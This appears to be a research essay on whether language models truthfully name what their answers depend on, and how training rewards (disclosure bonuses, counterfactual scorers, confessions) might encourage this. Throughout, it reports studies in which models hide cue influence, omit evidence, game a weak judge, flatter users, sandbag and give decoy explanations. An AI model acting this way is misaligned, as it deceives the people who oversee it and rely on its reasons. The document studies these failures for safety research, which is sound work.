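A model might omit its crux because it doesn't know what would change its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns over $50,000. The researchers asked each model about every combination of the facts, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. Then they asked the model to edit a case so that its answer would be different.

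The edits usually worked, but they were so large that they revealed little. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed in 46% of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models tended to change too little. On the income questions, only 36% of their edits changed the answer, down from 97%. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change about 15% of the time.

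Naming a crux is easier than this in one respect, because the bridge model has to identify only that the corrosion report matters, not the exact amount of corrosion that would change its decision. The results cast more doubt on whether a model can do the second half of crux disclosure, which is to state how confident it is and what evidence would be enough to change its conclusion.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability by having ten models edit film reviews and short inferences to reverse their own classifications. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When asked to identify their key rationale first, models made edits that more closely matched the evidence people had marked as important but reversed the classification less often. An experimenter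 who asks for a model's crux may similarly get the reason a person would find most natural.

Researchers disagree about how much models know about themselves. One team found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a different model trained to predict that same behaviour. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), critics reply that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself.

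A model may not need introspection to find its crux if it can test what it would decide without a given piece of information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were very bad at estimating this, so it let them query a copy of themselves that had not seen the information. The bridge model could send a copy the file without the corrosion report and read its recommendation. If that recommendation differed and the model still named cost as its crux, ignorance of the report's effect would be an unlikely explanation.

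### What private reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kenton and colleagues let their debaters think in a passage that neither the opponent nor the judge could see, so a researcher can compare what a debater considered with what it told the judge. The model playing the Old Bailey prosecutor mentioned a wife's testimony in its reasoning but not in its speech, so it didn't leave the testimony out because it had overlooked it. This doesn't show that the model's view of the case depended on the testimony.

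A private trace isn't automatically true, because it is more text from the same model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer. Models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their traces. Even honest traces can be hard to use. For the Qwen models that Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested, traces helped predictors less than explanations written for users. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the important considerations may have been harder to find in the traces.

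One way to find influences that a model's reasoning trace leaves out is to hold the model's response fixed and measure how a change to the prompt alters the probability of each next word. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) used this method on two small models in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* to study how a suggestion shapes a model's reasoning when the model never acknowledges it.

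An experimenter can also edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. This test needs the same kind of control as an edit to the file. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that such edits affected decisions mainly through the format of the reasoning, not its content. Deleting a sentence about corrosion from the bridge model's trace would therefore prove little unless replacing it with filler of the same length had a smaller effect.

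### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured both what a model's answers depend on and what it says they depend on, before and after training it to persuade. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) notes that little systematic work had compared training for persuasion with training for truth.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, provide part of the method. They trained models to say whether their answer would change if someone removed a cue, such as a suggested answer. The training examples described each model's original behaviour, but training shifted that behaviour somewhat. Guo and colleagues then compared the trained models' explanations with both the old and the new behaviour. Where the two conflicted, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. This happened only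 when the training also kept the model's behaviour fairly close to the original. The researchers always identified the cue in the question, so the models never had to find a crux themselves, and they had no listener to persuade.

The missing experiment needs cases with known answers and evidence that comes in separate items. Sports forecasts based on scouting reports, like those Reber and colleagues used, meet both requirements. Old Bailey trials have separate items of evidence, but nobody can now check who was guilty.

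The researchers would start with one model and train two sets of copies on the same cases for the same number of steps. Both sets would give an answer and argue for it, but one would be rewarded for convincing a judge and the other for answering correctly. The second set is the control, because any further training may change which evidence a model relies on and how it writes. Each set must include several copies, because comparing only one model from each could easily mislead. *Why2Speak* found more variation between repeated runs with the same reward than between runs with different rewards.

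To find the operative reasons, the researchers would replace each item of evidence with an irrelevant one of similar length, first one at a time and then in pairs. A file with eight items has 8 single replacements and 28 pairs, which makes 37 versions including the original. At 20 answers per version, 100 cases would take 74,000 answers for each copy at each stage, though the answers can be short.

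Researchers would collect the model's stated reasons in two settings. In the first, the model argues to a judge for the answer it chose, since it has no crux for a side it doesn't believe. In the second, a user sincerely asks which item would change the model's mind, with no judge involved. The wording must stay the same before and after training, because Rastogi's results depended heavily on whether he asked. Whoever codes the speeches should record which reason the model presents as decisive, without knowing which copy of the model wrote each speech.

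### Interpreting a fall from 70 to 45

Suppose the starting model has one crux in each of 100 cases and names it to the judge in 70. After persuasion training, it names the same crux in only 45. Copies trained for accuracy name it in 68, so training in general explains little of the drop. Any of the three look-alike states from the beginning of the report could produce this drop, but they differ on three further measurements.

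| State after training | Old crux still changes the answer | Speech names the current crux | Model names the current crux to a sincere user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, for comparison | 100 | 70 | 75 |
| Concealment | 100 | 45 | 75 |
| Changed grounds | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Lost self-knowledge | 100 | 45 | 50 |
| A mixture | 90 | 53 | 65 |

If the model is concealing its cruxes, its answers depend on the same evidence as before, and it can still tell a sincere user what that evidence is. If its grounds have changed, 35 of the 100 cases have a new crux. The model names the new crux in 25 of those cases and the old one, which still applies, in 45 of the other 65. It therefore names its real crux in 70 of the 100 cases, which makes it as open as it was before training. If the model has lost self-knowledge, it identifies its crux about as poorly for the user as for the judge.

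A real result would probably be a mixture. In the last row, 10 cases have a new crux, and the model names it in its speeches in 8 of them, which explains 8 of the 25 lost cases. The model's success with sincere users falls by 10 cases, which suggests lost self-knowledge. The gap between what it tells users and what it tells the judge grows from 5 cases to 12, and those 7 additional cases are the best candidates for concealment. These are net figures, and the model could have become more open in some cases and less open in others, so the researchers would also need to follow individual cases.

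The hardest states to tell apart are lost self-knowledge and a habit of concealment so strong that it continues with sincere users. Changing the judge would help. If a model has been hiding its reliance on an old inspection report, it should start to name the report once it learns that the new judge trusts such reports. A model that doesn't know its crux should not. But a model might also mention the report just to please the judge, so the researchers would include cases in which the file contains such a report but the answer doesn't depend on it. A model that calls the report decisive in those cases too is trying to please the judge.

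Researchers could also implant the cruxes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes training models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for several factors, then asking them in separate conversations how much each factor mattered. Models can't work out random weights from common sense, and untrained models' guesses were close to useless. If a model could report its implanted weights before persuasion training but not afterwards, it would either have lost that knowledge or be withholding it.

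Evidence from inside the model might show which is true. Guo and colleagues copied internal activity from one prompt to another and measured the effect on both the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model whose explanations followed its current behaviour and 0.53 in a model whose explanations did not. If the correlation stayed high after persuasion training but the model stopped naming its cruxes, withholding would become the more likely reason.

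## Rewarding models for disclosing their cruxes

Once researchers can test whether a model names its real crux, they can reward it for passing. Penalties made the Old Bailey prosecutors invent less evidence, but nothing discouraged them from leaving evidence out. A disclosure reward addresses omission directly, because the model gets it for telling the judge what its view rests on. The reward has to be large enough to make up for the cases the model loses by being candid.

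### The size of the bonus

The bridge model wins with probability 0.65 if it argues from cost and 0.50 if it discloses that it relies on the old corrosion report. Suppose a win is worth 1, and the developers add a bonus, B, whenever a scorer decides that the model has named its real crux. The scorer credits the true crux with probability 0.8 and a decoy with probability 0.3. The model's expected reward is then 0.50 + 0.8B if it discloses and 0.65 + 0.3B if it calls cost decisive. Disclosure has the higher expected reward when 0.5B exceeds 0.15, so the bonus must be greater than 0.30.

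In general, the bonus must exceed c/(t − f) to make disclosing a true crux more rewarding than naming a decoy. The term c is how much disclosure lowers the model's chance of winning, t is the chance that the scorer credits a true crux, and f is the chance that it credits a decoy.

| Scorer | t | f | Bonus must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| As above | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
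| Misses more true cruxes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Credits more decoys | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Close to guessing | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.50 |

If the scorer is only slightly better than guessing, the bonus has to be worth more than winning the case, so the model would mainly learn to please the scorer. If t and f are equal, no bonus is large enough.

A bonus that is too small can do harm. A model that argues from cost without calling it decisive earns 0.65 and no bonus. At B = 0.25, disclosure earns 0.70 but the decoy earns 0.725. Before the developers added the bonus, the model merely left out the corrosion report, but now it does best by giving the council member a false account of what convinced it.

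The necessary bonus can also rise during training, because the model tries many explanations and training reinforces the ones that score well. Suppose B is 0.40, so that disclosure earns 0.82 and the cost decoy earns 0.77. The model then gives "public safety" as the basis for its view. It loses no votes by doing so, and the scorer credits the answer 60% of the time because few edits to the file clearly contradict it. This new decoy earns 0.89. To make disclosure score higher again, the developers would have to raise the bonus above 0.75 or find a scorer that rejects vague answers.

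Even with a perfect scorer, training could give the council a candid adviser with worse judgement. If training makes the model's recommendation really depend on cost, the model can truthfully say so, win with probability 0.65, and collect the bonus as often as a model that discloses the corrosion report. Its expected reward is then 0.15 higher than if it disclosed the report, whatever the size of B. Developers can guard against this by holding the recommendation fixed while they train the explanation, or by also rewarding correct recommendations.

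A noisy scorer may also fail to teach the model anything. Guo and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to explain its answers and varied the share of training labels that matched its current behaviour. Its explanations tracked its behaviour when at least 70% of the labels matched, but not when 60% or fewer did. The training used imitation instead of a bonus, so the threshold may be different for reinforcement learning.

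### Removing the named crux

The most direct scorer removes the item the model named and gives the bonus if the model's answer changes.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a similar reward. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and recorded whether the answer changed. In the paper's example, a model asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report answers that he wanted to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model may switch to saying that he wanted to take credit. The reward was 1 if the model's explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. The insertion changed the answer in half the training cases, so always mentioning it would have earned no more than never mentioning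 it.

Before training, what the models' explanations mentioned had almost no correlation with what changed their answers. After training on inserted words, the correlation was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. After training on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it was 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. If a model mentions the hint half the time, a correlation of 0.66 means it chooses correctly whether to mention it in about 83% of cases. The skill transferred well to new sets of questions but poorly to new kinds of insertion. Llama trained on inserted words reached only 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no transfer from words to hints.

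Cheah and colleagues trained other copies to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. These copies learned to detect the influence about as well, but when asked to explain an answer, they often wrote that the word had not affected it. Training the Old Bailey prosecutors to detect fabrications likewise did little to stop them fabricating, so a model apparently has to be rewarded for disclosure itself.

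The result has two weaknesses. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered, and they never updated those labels, so some of the gain may come from the models' answers shifting towards them. The scorer also checked only for the inserted word, so a model could have earned the reward by mentioning its crux in passing and presenting something else as decisive.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models by imitation instead of with a reward. They blanked out each word of a short text in turn, found the one whose removal most lowered the model's confidence in its answer, and trained the model to name that word. For "I hate waking up early", the word would be "hate". They then tested whether blanking out the named word reversed the model's judgement of the text's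 sentiment. After training, the success rate rose from 12% to 30% for their 7-billion-parameter model and from 14% to 26% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

The models had learned to name one word, but they also improved when allowed to list several. Training a model to name the word that supported its answer also made it better at rewriting the sentence to reverse that answer. This suggests that the models learned more than an answer format. However, the smaller model became worse at naming the decisive word on news topics.

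Even the words that Doi and colleagues chose as training examples reversed the answer only about a third of the time, so most answers had no single word as their crux. A reward for naming one decisive item would give an honest answer no credit in such cases, and could encourage the model to rely on less evidence. For instance, if the bridge file contained two equally good corrosion reports, a model could get the reward by ignoring one of them. A better scorer would let the model name both reports, then remove them together. It would also have to penalize each extra item, because otherwise a model could always pass by naming the whole file.

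### Rewarding explanations that predict answers

Another scorer gives the bonus when a second model, the predictor, can infer from the explanation how the first model would answer if the question changed.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used this reward on models with up to 235 billion parameters. They planted cues in questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. A predictor used the model's reasoning to guess what the model would have answered without the cue. The model learned to imitate reasoning that led to right guesses and avoid reasoning that led to wrong ones. When its reasoning failed this test, an untrained copy of the model rewrote it to disclose the cue's influence. Cases counted five times as much when the reasoning determined whether the guess was right.

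On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In one case, a woman had eaten her husband's last doughnut and the user suggested that this was fine. The original model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. The trained model wrote in its reasoning that it would normally condemn the act but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still agreed with the user, but readers could see that the user's opinion had influenced its answer.

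The cues were easy to anticipate because they came from a short list of types. When another model wrote more varied changes to the questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four question sets the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better explanations. Training also helped less with cues against an answer. On a 100-point score that combines catching influence with avoiding false alarms, it raised the score from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one. A model trained this way might disclose a report that made it favour closing the bridge but omit one that made it reject repairs.

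#### When a prediction needs no crux

Predictions can be right for reasons unrelated to disclosure. In the bridge file, only one of the three items changes the recommendation when removed, so a predictor that always guesses "closure" is right two times in three. Even if naming the crux made every prediction right, t − f would be only 1/3 and the bonus would have to exceed 0.45. With eight items and one crux, it would have to exceed 1.2. Developers can lower this minimum to 0.30 by choosing tests so that the recommendation changes in half of them.

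*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) documents this problem in practice. The researchers asked language models to predict a text classifier's outputs, half of which were mistakes. A predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5, but some scored above 0.7 without any explanation, and explanations added little. To stop predictors from doing well without explanations, the researchers replaced the labels with neutral names, but then the most successful "explanation" only revealed which label each name stood for. They recommend testing more of the classifier's mistakes, using several predictors, and including an explanation that only leaks the labels, to check whether it scores highest.

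In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) rewarded a Llama model for stating rules that matched how it handled sensitive requests. At first, models often exploited this reward by claiming to follow the vague rule "be safe" everywhere, which might be true but gives a reader little idea of which requests the model will refuse. The researchers then required each rule to specify what the model would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also had a panel of model judges with conflicting moral theories score how well the rules matched the model's behavior, since a vague rule tends to divide such a panel. After this training, the model refused 92% of the requests that its rules implied it would refuse, up from 36%.

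Pres and colleagues could also keep the rules fixed and train the model's behaviour to match them. This cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. Such training is desirable when the rule is good, but it would make the bridge model start relying on cost because it had said it did. Hase and Potts noticed a smaller version of this risk. Giving the decisive cases more than five times the weight could make their models more likely to follow the cues, since the highest reward went to following a cue and admitting it.

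A predictor's ability affects which decoys succeed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated investigator that finds odd behaviour in a model and edits the prompt to discover the cause. They then trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour in the same style. On new cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the models made confident, specific claims about which edits would change their behaviour, and those claims were often wrong. The models were trained to imitate the investigator, without a scorer. But a developer who used a weak predictor as the scorer would have rewarded explanations that mislead a stronger one.

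### A separate honesty report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to prevent candour from reducing a model's reward, instead of compensating for the reduction. After answering, the model receives a prompt to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed them, and note any doubtful judgement calls. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

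OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Those cases include ones in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that it did not confess must be higher.

Confessions can become more honest even when the judge scoring them is weak. In one experiment, such a judge scored both the answers and the confessions on tasks with strict word counts. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, but over the same training its confessions improved until it admitted nearly all its failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the chances of success. If a model can solve a task honestly 10% of the time but trick the judge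 50% of the time, it gets more reward by cheating. Once it has cheated, it can easily show how, and it gets more reward by confessing honestly than by lying if the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time and lies only half the time.

A crux report could work similarly. The bridge model would argue its case to the council member and say only after the verdict which item its recommendation depended on. Since the model could no longer lose the case by being candid, c would be zero, and any bonus would favour an honest answer as long as the scorer credited true cruxes more often than decoys. The model would also have no reason to change its grounds, because it could argue from cost and still admit that it relied on corrosion.

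The drawback is that the council member learns the crux too late to consider it in her ruling. If she read the report before ruling, and her verdict determined the reward, the 0.15 loss from disclosing the crux would return. Developers could instead hide the report from the judge during training and show it to users afterwards, when no reward is at stake. This works only if the model stays as frank with users as it was with the scorer.

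The evidence that confessions would reveal cruxes is weaker than the evidence that they reveal broken rules. Barak and colleagues found that training seemed to make confessions worse in a test where a model could deliberately score low because a high score would prevent its deployment. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. In tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the model's reasoning. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the questions on a confession form honestly but never raise a problem that the form's designers did not think of.

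Models can also confess to things they did not do. In *Did you lie?*, a 2026 evaluation of lie detectors, a Llama model with no relevant training falsely confessed to four traits, including inventing citations, in response to 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them. Two Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that confessed in detail to goals nobody had given it. A scorer that accepts any embarrassing admission would encourage false confessions, so a crux report still needs to be checked with a counterfactual test.

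Training a model to confess changes the same parameters that produce its arguments. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training honest reporting into a small set of added parameters instead, which developers switch off while the main model works. Training these added parameters then cannot change the bridge model's recommendation or how it argues.

### A game of finding double cruxes

Two models could also earn a reward together. Suppose one model trusts the corrosion report and would close the bridge, while another suspects the report describes a different bridge and would keep this one open. They discuss the case and choose a claim together, such as "the report describes this bridge". The scorer then gives fresh copies of both models the file with that claim confirmed, and again with it refuted. Both models earn the bonus if they disagreed about the claim beforehand and would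 both close the bridge given one version of the file and both keep it open given the other.

Neither model loses anything by revealing a weak reason, because they win or lose together. But they could pass by naming the claim "the bridge is unsafe", which only restates their disagreement, so the scorer might accept only claims that a particular document or inspection could settle. It would also need to record each model's views before the discussion, to prevent the models from inventing a disagreement and then resolving it.

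Some disagreements have no good double crux, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk. If models were rewarded only for finding one, they would learn to invent one in these cases. Rewarding them for correctly reporting that none exists would help, although the scorer would have to search for one to check the report. A model that discloses its cruxes to a partner who shares its reward could also still hide them from a judge who does not, so success at finding double cruxes would be little evidence of how the model behaves when it is trying to persuade.

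### Disclosure against a competing reward

Hase and Potts, Cheah and colleagues, and Doi and colleagues all trained models without rewarding them for persuading anyone. Their results show that models can learn to disclose more when they lose no reward by doing so. In OpenAI's experiments, the reward for the answer sometimes encouraged cheating, but confessing never reduced that reward. None of these experiments tests whether a bonus of 0.30 would outweigh a 0.15 drop in the chance of winning.

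*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) comes closer, because its models faced a scorer that penalized disclosure. The researchers gave a Llama model algebra questions with their solutions and told it not to use the solutions. A reward model, standing in for a human judge, gave high scores to correct answers but lower ones to correct answers that admitted using the solution. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses admitting use of the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Replacing the solution with an unrelated one still lowered accuracy by 15 points, so the model was using the solution.

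Ferreira and colleagues then ran each question without the solution and told the reward model whether the answer changed. The reward model could then mark down responses that had secretly relied on the solution, and the number of misleading explanations fell. The equivalent in the bridge case would be telling the council member that the recommendation changes without the corrosion report. Hiding the report would then help much less. However, their reward model was rating answers, and the Llama model was not trying to change the reward model's mind about anything.

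Another approach is to teach disclosure first. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* trains models to acknowledge misleading cues, then rewards them for following new cues to wrong answers. Siegel (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, reports that this increased transparency about such shortcuts from 11% to 94%. The models evidently kept disclosing them even when rewarded for bad behaviour. But the reward did not depend on whether they admitted following a cue, so it put no direct pressure on disclosure.

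Researchers could test the bonus calculation by adding more copies of the model to the experiment that compares training for persuasion with training for accuracy. Each new copy would receive a reward for convincing the judge and a bonus of 0.15, 0.30 or 0.60 for naming its crux. After measuring the scorer's error rates and how much persuasion reward a model loses by naming its crux, they could predict which bonus should be large enough to increase disclosure. If disclosure didn't rise at that point, the models might lack the necessary self-knowledge, or they might have found a better decoy.

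### A check or a target

Developers could use these scorers only to evaluate models and never to train them. The main argument is that training on a test makes its results harder to interpret. Suppose an untrained model names its true crux in 70% of cases and a decoy in the rest. The scorer with t = 0.8 and f = 0.3 would credit it 65% of the time. A model trained on this scorer might name its true crux in only 10% of cases but have learned to name decoys that the scorer credits 60% of the time. The scorer would credit this model 62% of the time, almost as often as the untrained model, which names its true crux seven times as often.

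The usual reply is to use held-out tests, where developers train with one scorer and evaluate with another that uses different edits, cues and predictors. Hase and Potts tested a model on cues it had never seen in training, and it still scored about 81 out of 100. But their method barely worked on cues against an answer, and Cheah and colleagues' models mostly failed to carry their skill from inserted words to hints. These failures show that held-out tests are useful, but also that changing the questions is not enough, because a model's skill may depend on the kind of influence being tested. And if developers keep revising their training until the held-out score improves, they are slowly training on that test too.

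A further objection is that models may not be able to identify their cruxes reliably. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own conduct from descriptions of situations. Their direct self-reports had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and understated harmful behaviour. If a model can't identify its cruxes, a bonus for naming them would reward plausible guesses and would probably produce decoys.

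Training can supply some of the missing knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour, and the models improved substantially on new kinds of prompts. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the skill seems to be general knowledge of the model's behaviour that an outsider can also learn.

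If so, the arguer may not need to disclose anything. The council's software could remove items from the file one at a time, ask for new recommendations, and print the most influential item beside the model's speech. With eight items and 20 answers each, that takes 160 short answers. Where the causes are less obvious, Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at one or two dollars, which is affordable for an important decision but expensive for every step of a long training run. This would not work for a crux that isn't in the file, such as a resemblance to bridges the model read about in training, and the model's own account may then be the only lead.

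Disclosure may also make a model less persuasive when we would want it to persuade. Suppose the bridge model makes a thousand recommendations and 800 are right. It persuades the council to accept 650 by arguing from cost, of which 520 are right and 130 wrong. If disclosure makes the council equally wary of good and bad recommendations, it accepts 400 right ones and 100 wrong ones, losing 120 good decisions to avoid 30 bad ones. But if the council uses the disclosure to check the corrosion reports, it might accept 448 right recommendations and 52 wrong ones, losing 72 good decisions to avoid 78 bad ones. The acceptance rate falls by 0.15 in both cases. Disclosure is worth least when the listener can only react to how weak the crux sounds, and more when someone can investigate it.

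Having the model disclose its crux on request would reduce this drawback. The model could argue from premises it shares with the council member, as a good adviser often does, and name its own crux when she asks what would change its mind. Asking helps somewhat even without training. When Hase and Potts described their test to an untrained Qwen model, its score rose by about 11 points, compared with 36 for training. But a council member who has heard a convincing argument about repair bills has little reason to ask whether the model's crux is something else. The software could ask on her behalf after every recommendation and show her the answer before she votes.
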